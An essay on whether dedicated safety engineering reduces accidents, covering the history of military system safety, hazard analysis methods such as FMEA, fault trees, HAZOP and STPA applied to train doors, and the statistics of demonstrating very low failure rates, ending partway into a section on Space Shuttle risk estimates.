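# Whether dedicated safety engineering reduces accidents in complex, fast-moving technical systems

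## Three ways of reducing accidents, and why their effects are hard to measure

Safety engineering is the work of finding out how a technical system could cause harm and changing the system to prevent it. It became a separate discipline after the Second World War, in military aviation, missiles, nuclear power and the chemical industry, and now has its own methods, standards and specialist staff. Two older practices have the same aim. Investigators study accidents so that engineers can correct the causes, and employers, courts and the public hold operators responsible for what went wrong. There is less evidence than one would expect, given the field's age, about whether safety engineering prevents accidents that the older practices would not have prevented.

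### Accidents, hazards, risk and reliability

An accident is an unplanned event that causes a loss. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson counts any loss that people care about, including pollution, a failed mission or lost money. The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) uses the word "mishap" instead and limits the losses to death, injury, occupational illness, and damage to equipment or property.

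A hazard is an earlier state of the system that leads to an accident if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. In the military standard's example, fuel is not itself a hazard, but fuel in the wrong place is. Engineers look for hazards because the accident can still be prevented at that point. The textbook chapter *What is System Safety?* gives the examples of an overheating chemical reactor whose emergency cooling system can still start, and an object on a collision course with a car whose driver can still swerve. If the driver swerves in time, the result is a near miss, an event that could have become an accident but did not. Risk combines how bad the loss could be with how likely it is.

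Leveson defines safety as freedom from accidents, while the Department of Defense defines it as freedom from the conditions that can cause them. A missile silo with a fatal design flaw that has not yet caused an accident is therefore safe by Leveson's definition but unsafe by the Department's. Accident records can measure safety only in Leveson's sense.

Safety also differs from reliability, which is the probability that something does what its specification requires for a given time under given conditions. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes an accident at a chemical plant in England that shows the difference. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had instructions that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm.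 One day a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox just after the catalyst had gone in, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. As instructed, the computer sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

Every component in that plant met its specification, so better components would not have helped. A rule that the water valve opens before the catalyst valve would have helped. Conversely, a system can fail often without causing harm. A nuclear power station that shuts down at every doubtful reading supplies electricity unreliably, but each shutdown leaves it in a safe state. Aircraft designers cannot always rely on shutdown, because an aircraft in flight may have no safe way to stop.

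### Three claims about causes

Blame, learning and safety engineering each rest on a different claim about where accidents come from.

Blame treats the person at the controls as the cause of an accident. If a careless pilot caused a crash, retraining or dismissing that pilot should prevent another, and the threat of punishment should make other pilots take more care. The US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and 8,547 people died in them. Most of the blame fell on pilots, according to Leveson's white paper, though many flight engineers in industry thought that explanation too simple. If a cockpit layout makes a particular mistake easy, the replacement pilot will sooner or later make it too. Assigning responsibility also serves to compensate the people harmed and share the burden fairly. *What is System Safety?* treats this as valuable in its own right, so evidence that blame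 prevents few accidents would not by itself be a reason to stop holding people liable.

Learning from accidents means finding the defect that caused one and removing it before it causes another. Aviation engineers call this "fly-fix-fly". Investigators reconstruct the crash, engineers change the design or the procedure, and the lesson eventually enters codes and regulations. Each kind of accident therefore has to happen at least once before the method can prevent it. The method works best when the next system closely resembles the last one. Leveson credits it with part of the success of commercial aviation, where designs change slowly, and reports that accident rates rose on aircraft with new technology such as fly-by-wire controls, which put a computer between the pilot and the control surfaces.

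Safety engineering rests on the most ambitious claim, that people can find hazards before a system hurts anyone and then design them out or keep them under control. Leveson cites an estimate that 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety are made early in a project, when a change means revising a drawing rather than rebuilding a plant. But this approach depends on analysts' foresight, and they widely accept that for practical purposes they cannot know whether their list of hazards is complete.

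### From aircraft to missiles

The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) begins its history of system safety with two 1946 conference papers, by Amos Wood and William Stieglitz. Stieglitz argued that safety was a speciality like aerodynamics, that ordinary engineers could not be expected to master it alongside their other work, and that an aircraft manufacturer needed a safety group with the same standing as its stress or weights group.

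Dedicated safety engineering already had advocates, but it became a contractual requirement because of ballistic missiles. When the United States developed the Atlas and Titan intercontinental missiles in the 1950s, safety was nobody's specific job. Every designer, manager and engineer shared the responsibility, and problems at the boundaries between their parts of the system went unnoticed until it was too late. The accidents could not be blamed on pilots, because there were none, and the liquid propellants made failures violent. Within 18 months of entering service, four of the 71 Atlas F missiles had blown up in their silos during operational tests.

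Leveson quotes an Air Force manual on several of these losses. In one silo, the designers had chosen the elevator's counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile to the surface for firing. They had not considered that after an exercise the missile would have to be lowered with its fuel still aboard. On the first attempt to lower one, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet, and then the missile dropped. Another silo burned after staff continued a test against the advice of the safety engineer, who had seen the oxygen concentration rising. This was an early sign that finding a hazard is of little use without the authority to act on it. Correcting all the deficiencies that investigators found would have cost so much that the military retired the weapon and brought forward its successor, Minuteman. Because nuclear warheads were involved, waiting for the first accident was unacceptable.

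The Air Force's missile division opened a system safety office in July 1960. The Air Force Safety Agency's handbook dates the division's first system-wide specification, BSD Exhibit 62-41, to April 1960 in one passage and April 1962 in another. The later date is almost certainly right, because it fits the document's number and Leveson also gives 1962. In the autumn of that year the Minuteman programme became the first to make system safety a contract deliverable. A broader specification, MIL-S-38130, extended the requirement to aircraft, space and electronic systems in September 1963, and MIL-STD-882 extended it to all the armed services in 1969. Leveson dates MIL-STD-882 to June, but the cover of the Department of Defense's 1977 revision gives 15 July. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) continues this series of standards.

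Exhibit 62-41 contained an order of preference that later standards kept. Engineers should first design the system to minimize the hazard, then add safety devices, then warning devices, and only then rely on special procedures. This order put the operator's good conduct last, whereas the practice of blaming pilots had relied mostly on it.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Stieglitz recognised in 1946 that when an accident does not occur, nobody can prove that a particular design feature prevented it. The handbook partly addresses this problem with case histories. On the PAVE LOW helicopter, a safety engineer found that a loss of voltage in a radar circuit would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. He contacted the programmes for two other aircraft that used the same system, and all of them quickly stopped flying certain low-level missions until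 engineers had corrected the fault.

Cases like this are good evidence that safety engineers find dangerous faults that other people have missed, but they give little evidence of how much this reduces accidents. Some of those faults would never have met the conditions that turn a hazard into an accident, and test crews or mechanics would have caught others. No one knows how many hazards the same engineers overlooked. The handbook calls the risk from these overlooked hazards "unidentified risk" and describes it as real, important and not measurable.

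Comparing accident rates looks more promising, but the comparison can be confounded, meaning that something other than the safety programme differs between the groups and could account for the result. The US Navy flew two fighters on somewhat similar missions: the F-4, which had no formal system safety programme, and the F-14, whose airframe had one. Through 1981, material failure caused 9.52 accidents per 100,000 flight hours on the F-4 and 5.77 on the F-14, which is 39 percent lower. The Air Force Safety Agency declines to call this proof, because technology had advanced between the two designs, the aircraft flew in different environments, and different contractors built them.

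Careful organisations rarely adopt one safeguard at a time, which makes confounding worse. Commercial aviation combines reliability targets for components, fail-safe design, accident investigation, cautious changes and tight regulation. Researchers cannot tell from its overall safety record which of these reduced accidents. The same problem affects the dispute over whether software safety standards prevent accidents.

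A safety record can also look successful by one measure and not by another. Air Force accident rates fell from over 10 per 100,000 flight hours in the mid-1950s to under 2 in the late 1980s, but the annual cost of accidents rose from around $100 million to nearly $1 billion as aircraft became far more expensive. Neither trend isolates the effect of safety engineering.

Fighter aircraft crash often enough for their accident rates to be compared, but in most systems that people worry about, serious accidents are too rare. Suppose a type of plant has one serious accident every ten years on average, and a safety programme halves that rate. A plant without the programme has a 37 percent chance of having no accident in a decade, and a plant with it has a 61 percent chance. A decade without an accident is therefore weak evidence that the programme works. To show the halving by the usual statistical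 conventions (a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect), a researcher would need about 45 accidents among plants without the programme and 23 among an equal number with it. At one accident per decade, that means roughly 450 plant-years of operation in each group. Few industries have enough comparable plants, and fewer still keep their technology unchanged for long enough. Similar arithmetic limits what testing can show before a system enters service.

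Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead because safety programmes often start just after a disaster. NASA concentrated on the safety of its industrial workers until a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, and only then built an extensive system safety programme for its spacecraft. The US Navy's submarine safety programme likewise dates from the loss of the *Thresher* in 1963. If twenty identical factories each average two accidents a year, the unluckiest will typically have about five in any one year. If the owner then sends safety engineers to that factory, its expected number for the following year is two, even if the engineers do nothing. This effect, called regression to the mean, would look like a 60 percent improvement. To avoid this error, the owner can compare the factory with others that had an equally bad year and received no programme, or with its own long-term average. The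 first comparison is not available for a single space agency or submarine fleet.

The difficulty of measuring these effects weakens the pessimists' case as well as the enthusiasts'. In the preface to her 2011 book, Leveson recalls becoming discouraged around 2000 because accidents seemed to continue much as before, despite engineers' hard work on safety analyses. She blamed techniques designed for simpler, pre-digital machines. She had spent two decades in the field, but she was reporting an impression rather than a count of accidents, and her book offers a replacement for those techniques. The Air Force Safety Agency states without qualification that investments in system safety pay off, but it does so in a handbook for its own system safety managers.

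Its best argument is that a safety programme can be worth its cost even if its effect can't be measured precisely. The contractor's share of the F-14 safety programme cost about $5 million over ten years, less than a third of the price of one aircraft. If the programme prevented a single loss in that time, it paid for itself, though one loss is far too small a difference for any comparison of accident rates to detect. The argument is less helpful where safety work is expensive or delays a product by years, because whether the work is worthwhile then depends on how large the benefit is.

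### Where the approaches overlap

The three approaches could not be compared cleanly even with perfect records, because each one uses the products of the others. Many standards consist of lessons from past accidents. The Department of Defense's 1977 standard, a founding text of the preventive approach, required programmes to consider historical safety data from other systems where appropriate. The term "system safety" may have first appeared in a 1954 paper by the aviation safety pioneer C. O. Miller on applying the lessons of accident investigations to design. Investigators also use tools from safety engineering. When they know that a part failed but not why, they often use a fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers developed for analysing designs, to list the possible causes and check them one by one.

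So the useful comparison is between an organisation that already investigates its accidents and holds people responsible, and the same organisation with dedicated safety engineering added. The difference is likely to vary with the system. Safety engineering may add little when the project is a modest change to a familiar airliner, because decades of investigations have already uncovered many of the hazards. The engineers who built Atlas had no such record to draw on, and they could not respond to an accident by retraining the pilot because Atlas did not have one.

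## Finding hazards before an accident

Without a record of past accidents, engineers have only the design to study. In a hazard analysis, they work through a fixed set of questions about it, so that the search does not depend on what happens to come to mind. In 2014, the Finnish research centre VTT reviewed hazard analysis methods for nuclear control systems. The review covered the traditional methods of failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), fault trees, and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), as well as the newer system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Each method starts from a different question, so analysts who use one may notice hazards that users of another miss.

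### The doors of a train

The automatic doors of a train are simple enough to take through all four methods. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, used them to explain STPA, which he helped to develop. He wants to prevent three accidents: a passenger falls out of the train, a closing door hits someone, or an emergency traps people inside. Three hazards can lead to them:

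1. The doors close on someone in the doorway.
2. The doors open when the train is not lined up with a platform.
3. People cannot get out during an emergency.

Suppose a train's door controller, a small computer, receives four signals: whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether someone is in the doorway, and whether there is an emergency. It is programmed to open the doors when the train has stopped at a platform. A separate mechanical lock holds the doors shut while the wheels are turning.

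### FMEA and fault trees

An FMEA starts with a list of components. For each one, the analyst writes down how it could fail, what might cause the failure, and what would happen to the whole system. Part of the result for the doors might look like this:

| Component | Failure | Possible cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway sensor | Signals "clear" when someone is there | Dirt | Doors close on a passenger |
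| Doorway sensor | Signals "blocked" when nobody is there | Damage | Doors keep reopening and the train leaves late |
| Door motor | Does not run | Worn gear | Doors stay shut, possibly in an emergency |
| Lock | Does not hold | Broken spring | None, as long as the controller keeps the doors shut |

In a common extension, FMECA, the analyst also rates how severe and how probable each effect is, and uses the ratings to rank the failures. Reliability engineers devised the method for weapons in 1949, and by the 1970s it had spread to civil aviation, cars and offshore oil. The method makes it hard to overlook a component. But Thomas points out that analysts spend as much effort on harmless failures, like the late departure in the second row, as on dangerous ones. They also consider one failure at a time, so the broken lock looks harmless in the table, although it removes the only protection against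 a faulty controller.

Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in 1961 to find out which combinations of failures could launch a Minuteman missile by accident. The analyst starts with an unwanted event, identifies what could cause it, and then does the same for each cause. The analyst joins causes with AND where all of them are necessary and with OR where any one is enough.

Take "the doors open while the train is moving" as the unwanted event. The lock must fail (L), and the motor must drive the doors open. The motor will do that if the controller's output circuit sticks in the "open" position (C), or if the controller receives a false "stopped" signal (S) together with an "at platform" signal (P). In symbols, the event occurs when

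L AND (C OR (S AND P)),

which is the same as (L AND C) OR (L AND S AND P). The sets {L, C} and {L, S, P} are the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations that are enough to cause the event. The lock belongs to both, so it is the first part to improve. Analysts who know how probable each failure is can also estimate the probability of the unwanted event, though such estimates have problems of their own.

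The diagram organizes the logic, but the analyst has to supply the events. For example, the "at platform" signal can be correct even when a train runs through a station without stopping, because the train is beside a platform for a few seconds. An analyst who wrote "platform sensor fails" would have missed this case, and nothing in the tree would have revealed the omission. There is also no rule for when to stop breaking down causes. According to Thomas, analysts often stop where the causes become complicated, which may be where the important ones are.

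### HAZOP

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry, where a team that knows the plant goes through its drawings pipe by pipe. At each pipe, the leader reads out guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", and the team asks what each would mean there. For example, "reverse" applied to a flow of acid means acid running backwards into the storage tank. For every deviation that could occur, the team records the causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and any action needed.

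A team can treat "open the doors" as a function and apply the same words to it. "No" means the doors stay shut, "less" means they open only partway, and "late" means they open after passengers have begun to panic. "Other than" means something happens that differs from what the designer intended, and a team with railway experience would soon think of doors opening on the wrong side of the train.

Because HAZOP starts from deviations, the team does not need to assume that a part has broken. But the guide words supply only the questions. A team that has never run a railway will have fewer answers, so the quality of the hazard list depends heavily on who takes part.

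### STPA

The older methods work especially poorly for software, which does what its programmers wrote and does not wear out like a spring. Thomas reports that most software-related accidents trace back to flawed requirements, meaning that the program correctly followed a specification that was wrong. Analysts often leave software out of a fault tree or enter it as a single box marked "software failure", from which a programmer cannot tell what to correct.

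STPA's developers treat safety as a control problem. In their view, accidents happen when the commands that people and computers give do not keep a system within safe limits, whether or not a component has failed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the method into four steps.

**Losses and hazards.** The analysts agree on which losses to prevent, where the system ends and its environment begins, and which hazards could lead to those losses. For the doors, this step produces the lists above.

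The analysts draw the **control structure**, a diagram of who or what gives commands, to whom, and what information comes back. The door controller commands the motor and receives signals from the sensors. The driver and station staff can go above it in the diagram, with the railway's managers above them. The analysts also record the information each controller needs to act safely, called its *process model*. The door controller's process model consists of the four signals.

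**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts ask about four ways in which it could be unsafe. Thomas's answers for the doors include these:

| Way of being unsafe | Command to open | Command to close |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | During an evacuation | Before the train moves off |
| Given when it causes a hazard | While the train is moving | While someone is in the doorway |
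| Too early, too late or out of order | Late in an emergency | Before passengers have finished boarding |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Opening stops too soon in an emergency | Closing stops before the doors are fully shut |

Finally, the analysts identify causal scenarios, which are the ways each unsafe action could happen. They examine the sensors, the controller's rules, the motor and the information passing between them.

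Suppose the engineers ask why the controller might not open the doors during an evacuation. One possible reason is a broken wire in the emergency signal, which an FMEA would also find. But suppose the train stops forty metres short of a platform with smoke in one carriage. The sensors correctly detect that there is an emergency and that the train has stopped away from a platform. The controller's rule allows it to open the doors only at a platform, so the passengers stay inside even though no component has failed. Whoever wrote the rule was thinking about people falling out and forgot that they might need to escape. The engineers can correct it by having the controller open the doors when the train has stopped and there is either a platform or an emergency.

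In other scenarios the information itself is wrong. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to switch off the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the legs detected the landing, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, and the software switched the engines off 40 metres above the surface. People also act on what they can sense. In an example from Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the small dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so the pilots kept braking harder and for longer than they needed to. An engineer who looked only at the pedals would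 have fitted stronger ones and missed this cause.

### How far the search can be automated

Thomas shows that a computer can do part of the third step. He describes each candidate for an unsafe control action by the controller, the command, whether the controller gives or withholds it, and the context. The door controller's four signals each have two possible values, which makes 2⁴ = 16 contexts. The controller can give or withhold each of four commands (open, stop opening, close and stop closing), so there are 4 × 2 × 16 = 128 candidates, not counting differences in timing. The computer lists them all, and the engineers cross out the harmless ones. Each remaining candidate translates directly into a requirement, such as "the controller must not open the doors while the train is moving".

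The list can also reveal contradictions. If giving a command in some context causes one hazard and withholding it causes another, no rule for the controller can be safe, and the engineers have to change something else. For example, if fire breaks out on a moving train, opening the doors risks a fall, but keeping them shut traps the passengers with the fire. In Thomas's table, the doors stay shut on the assumption that passengers can walk into the next carriage, so the designers must make sure they can.

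His own example contains a less obvious conflict. He defines opening the doors away from a platform as a hazard, but his table marks it as safe when the train has stopped in an emergency. A strict application of his test would have flagged this conflict. The answer comes from a human judgement about which danger is worse, and most people would agree that escaping a fire matters more than avoiding a drop onto the track.

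The list of 128 is complete only for the signals the engineers chose. None of the four signals records which side of the train the platform is on, so no combination of them can describe doors opening on the wrong side. A HAZOP team might have noticed this hazard within minutes. The engineers can add the platform side as a fifth signal, but only once someone has thought of it.

The older methods can also uncover the evacuation scenario. A HAZOP team that asked why the doors might not open could find the faulty rule, and so could someone who drew a fault tree for "passengers cannot get out". STPA makes an analyst more likely to ask about the rule itself, but how much more likely depends on the analyst and has to be tested by experiment.

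*Safety Analysis and Design Improvement* (2025), an MIT thesis, found a similar hazard by applying STPA to plans for more automated driving on the Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka. In one scenario, a train departs while a passenger stands undetected between the train's doors and the doors along the platform edge. The thesis claims only that traditional methods "might overlook" such cases, not that they did.

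### What to do about a hazard

Once analysts have found a hazard, engineers have to decide what to do about it. The order of preference that the Air Force gave its Minuteman contractors still applies, usually with five levels. For the passenger caught between two sets of doors, the options might be:

1. **Remove the hazard.** Build the platform doors so close to the train that nobody fits in between.
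2. **Reduce it by design.** Make the train pull away very slowly at first, so that anyone caught has a better chance of getting free.
3. **Add a protective device.** Fit a sensor in the gap that prevents the train from leaving.
4. **Warn.** Show the driver a light when something is in the gap.
5. **Train.** Instruct staff to look along the platform before departure.

Measures further down the list depend on more things going right at the moment of danger. A gap too narrow for a person works without power, maintenance or anyone's attention. The sensor and its connection to the brakes both have to work. With the light, the driver also has to see the warning, believe it and react in time. The driver may not believe it, because people who have had many false alarms tend to ignore the real one. With training alone, there is no warning, and safety depends on the memory of staff who may have watched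 a thousand safe departures.

Protective devices can also create hazards. Thrust reversers help an aircraft slow down after landing but are dangerous in the air, so designers install software that blocks them until the aircraft is on the ground. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not trigger, so the reversers stayed off. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed and increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated instead and hit the embankment of a road. The lock on the train doors needs the same scrutiny, because it could trap passengers in a fire if it failed to release.

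Engineers often end up at the third level because they start late. According to Leveson, hazard analysis of chemical plants often took place near the end of design or after construction, when adding protective equipment was the only change that did not require costly rebuilding. STPA can start earlier, as its advocates point out, because analysts can begin with a sketch of who controls what, while an FMEA of components has to wait until there are components to list.

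### What comparisons of the methods have found

All four methods leave things out. Thomas gives two examples of fault trees from air traffic control. One analyzes how a controller could fail to notice that two aircraft are on a collision course. It includes a missing alert and an alert mistaken for a false alarm, but not an alert that the controller doesn't see. The other, which concerns a check on the difference in speed between two aircraft, includes doing the check wrongly but not failing to do it. These omissions show that trained analysts can miss simple things, but we can't infer how often they do, because Thomas picked the examples to illustrate a weakness.

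The boldest claims for STPA come from its developers. Leveson and Thomas write that in many comparisons with fault trees, FMECA, HAZOP and event trees (which work forwards from an initial failure), analysts using STPA found every scenario that the others had found and many more, in less time. They add that in some cases only STPA identified the cause of an accident that had already happened but was unknown to the analysts. Their handbook gives no figures for these claims and refers readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. People who found no advantage in STPA would have had less reason to present there, so the unanimous result is weaker evidence than it seems.

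Kim's *STPA to Subsea* summarises a 2006 study of the US missile defence system, which had already been through standard hazard analyses. Two people spent three months on an STPA of it and found so many flaws that deployment was delayed six months while engineers fixed them. The delay is better evidence than a count of hazards, because a programme under pressure to deploy is unlikely to have accepted it for trivial findings. But new analysts might have found some of the same flaws with any method. Kim also describes a trial by the Japanese space agency, JAXA, on an unmanned spacecraft, in which STPA reproduced everything in the existing fault tree analysis and found further hazards. The overlap would be unsurprising if the analysts had seen the fault trees beforehand.

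The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, is a more independent judge of STPA because it did not invent the method. EPRI concluded from its research on digital control systems in nuclear plants that no single method, in its current form, could deal with all of their hazards. The procedure it now uses, HAZCADS, combines STPA with fault trees. *Risk Informed Design* (Gibson, 2022) calls STPA "efficient and proven" and mentions several EPRI workshops and experiments that evaluated it. EPRI's decision to adopt STPA is some evidence in its favour. But EPRI also kept the fault trees, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that STPA finds everything they do at lower cost, unless EPRI wanted the trees mainly for their probabilities. In 2021 the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published a more guarded judgement that STPA "can be more effective"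 for hazards with systemic causes. Thomas co-wrote that publication too.

Many of these comparisons judge a method by how many scenarios its users write down. This favours methods that make users write a lot, and it counts a doubtful scenario the same as a deadly one. Blind tests, in which analysts study a system without knowing that it has had an accident, are much better because their findings can be checked against what happened. But choosing an accident in which no component failed favours STPA, which was designed for that kind of accident. A fair test would use a random sample of accidents, including many in which components failed.

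A comparison of hazard-analysis methods would also need several teams per method, because with only one team each, nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the people using it. Even three teams per method would be too few. If three teams used STPA and three used fault trees, the clearest possible result would be that every team using one method found the cause and no team using the other did. If the method made no difference and exactly three of the six teams succeeded, a split this clean, in either direction, would still happen by chance 10 percent of the time. With four teams per method and four successes, the figure is about 3 percent. Even a perfect split therefore requires at least eight teams, divided equally, to meet the usual 5 percent standard, and a more realistic result requires more.

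### Estimating what everyone missed

Independent teams can also help estimate how many hazards remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing what fraction of a second catch is marked. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards in a design, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it presumably found about half of all the hazards, which puts the total at about 60. Together the teams have listed 50, so about 10 remain.

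This partly measures what the Air Force's handbook called unmeasurable. But the calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, teams tend to notice the same obvious hazards, so their lists overlap more than the calculation assumes and its estimate of the hazards not yet found is too low. Two teams using FMEA might produce almost identical lists that both omit the faulty evacuation rule. It makes more sense to give the teams different methods, although the assumption of equal difficulty then becomes even less realistic.

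A more direct check is to see, after an accident, whether the plant's hazard analysis included it. To find out what share of accidents analysts had foreseen, researchers would need to do this for a large sample, using each analysis as it stood just before the accident. They would also need to decide in advance what counts as foreseeing an accident, because an entry as vague as "explosion" would cover many refinery accidents without helping engineers prevent them.

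Accidents that nobody foresaw need different remedies from those that people foresaw but did not prevent. People thought the emergency procedures at Three Mile Island were safe until the partial meltdown in 1979, after which investigators found errors in them. Better analysis might have helped there. The Texas City refinery, which exploded in 2005, already had a safe procedure. Thomas reports that operators should have released hydrocarbons through a venting system, but sent them up a stack into the open air. Supervisors had encouraged this shortcut, which made startup much faster and had worked many times before. Another hazard analysis could have recorded the danger, but staff were already not following the procedure for avoiding it.

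Finding more hazards therefore reduces accidents only if engineers act on the findings and operators keep the safeguards working. Few studies follow an analysis that far. By the same statistical conventions as before, detecting a reduction of one fifth would take about 350 accidents in one group and 280 in the other. Missile silos and reactors will never have that many accidents, but a busy railway might if researchers counted every minor injury at its doors.

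## Estimating the probability of rare accidents

Engineers usually find more hazards in a hazard analysis than they can deal with at once, so they have to decide which to address first. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) helps them do this by letting them calculate how likely an accident is from the probabilities of the events that would lead to it. According to the slide presentation *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, the analyst asks what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. The likelihood is often the hardest to establish, because the accidents people fear most happen too rarely for analysts to estimate it by counting past cases.

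### Multiplying and adding

Analysts first assign a probability to each event at the bottom of a fault tree. Where AND joins two events, they multiply the probabilities, provided that neither event makes the other more likely. Where OR joins them, they add the probabilities. Adding double-counts the cases in which both events happen, but the error is negligible when the events are rare.

Suppose an aircraft's flight computer can read the airspeed from either of two sensors, and each sensor fails 1 in every 10,000 times the computer needs it. The computer also loses its reading if the circuit connecting it to the sensors fails, which happens 1 in every million times. Both sensors fail together 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 of those times, or 1 in 100 million. Adding the circuit failures brings the total chance of losing the reading to 1.01 in a million. Nearly all of the risk comes from the circuit,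 so the engineers should improve that first.

### Failures that share a cause

Multiplying the sensors' failure probabilities is valid only if the sensors fail independently. But ice might block both at once, or a mechanic might make the same mistake on each. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several safeguards they had assumed were independent.

If 5 percent of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables both sensors, that cause produces a double failure on 0.05 × 1/10,000 of demands, or 5 in a million. Coincidences among the other 95 percent of failures add less than 0.01 in a million. The total is about 500 times the rate from the first calculation. A fleet that makes two million demands a year would therefore have ten double failures a year instead of one every 50 years.

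A third sensor of the same type would hardly help, because ice that blocks two would probably block the third. A sensor that works on a different physical principle would be more useful. Leveson explains that nuclear engineers rely on this kind of difference when they calculate very low accident probabilities. They assume that a reactor disturbance, a protection system failure and a breach of the physical barriers are independent events, because different physics governs each. She adds that replacing physical devices with software invalidates this assumption.

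Several teams can write the same program separately, in the hope that their mistakes will differ. John Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent (Butler and Finelli, 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version gets an input wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, conclude that separate versions improve reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would imply.

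Testing may not reveal the dependence. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and a computer that takes the majority answer. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. If two actually failed together once in 10 million hours, about 300 times as often, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

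### What a clean record can prove

Engineers could avoid these assumptions by running the whole system and counting its accidents. Suppose accidents happen at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of having none in T hours is

e^(−λT).

If the true accident rate λ is 3/T, the probability of no accidents in T hours is about 5 percent, and at higher rates it is lower. Statisticians therefore call 3/T the 95 percent upper bound on the rate after T hours without an accident.

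Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, a figure that excluded software faults. Demonstrating that rate requires 3/T to equal one in a billion, so T is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years. The requirement is still reasonable, because if a system just meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one catastrophic failure from that system in 30 years, and each aircraft contains many such systems.

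Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, reach a larger number because they set a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights and calculate the average wait for the first failure. That wait is 10 billion hours of operation, or 1.14 million years for one unit and 114 years for 10,000 units running at once.

The result does not depend on this choice of statistics. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if someone with no prior opinion of a program sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, they should expect it to run for another t hours with probability t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the tester can be 50 percent confident of another 1,000, but 95 percent confident of only about another 53.

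Correcting each fault as it appears does not remove the difficulty of estimating the probability of rare accidents. In data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost 12-fold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later corrections remove less and less of the risk. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and testers would need another long run to be confident that it had not.

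Littlewood and Strigini return to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They accept that cheaper computers allow much longer simulated tests, but doubts about the simulation then matter more, including doubts about whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong is correct.

### Relying on other evidence

Airliners enter service long before they have flown a billion hours, so regulators must be relying on something besides the test record. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest how this could be justified. Careful development might make assessors 99 percent confident that the software has no dangerous faults at all, and such software would never cause a catastrophe however long it flew. If p is the probability that the software is free of these faults, and f is the probability that faulty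 software fails on any one flight, the chance of n flights without a failure is

p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ.

The chance of completing n flights without an accident is never below p, the probability that the software has no fault. Past flights provide some protection in case it does have one. Researchers have found that, for values of p above 90 percent, the chance of success is well above p if the flights already completed number more than a tenth of n. Regulators could therefore approve a small fleet for six months and use its record to approve a larger one. Starting from 1,000 test flights, five tenfold steps would lead to 100 million.

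The weak point is the estimate of p. The proposed ways to estimate it include asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail, and checking how many such systems had never failed in use. Rushby and colleagues acknowledge that both methods have weaknesses. A major software update would also make the earlier flights less relevant.

British nuclear guidelines avoided the need for such confidence by barring designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed to be safer than that, designers had to add separate protection.

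### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, NASA's director of Shuttle operations, Bryan O'Connor, gave the official figure as 1 in 10,000, not the managers' 1 in 100,000.

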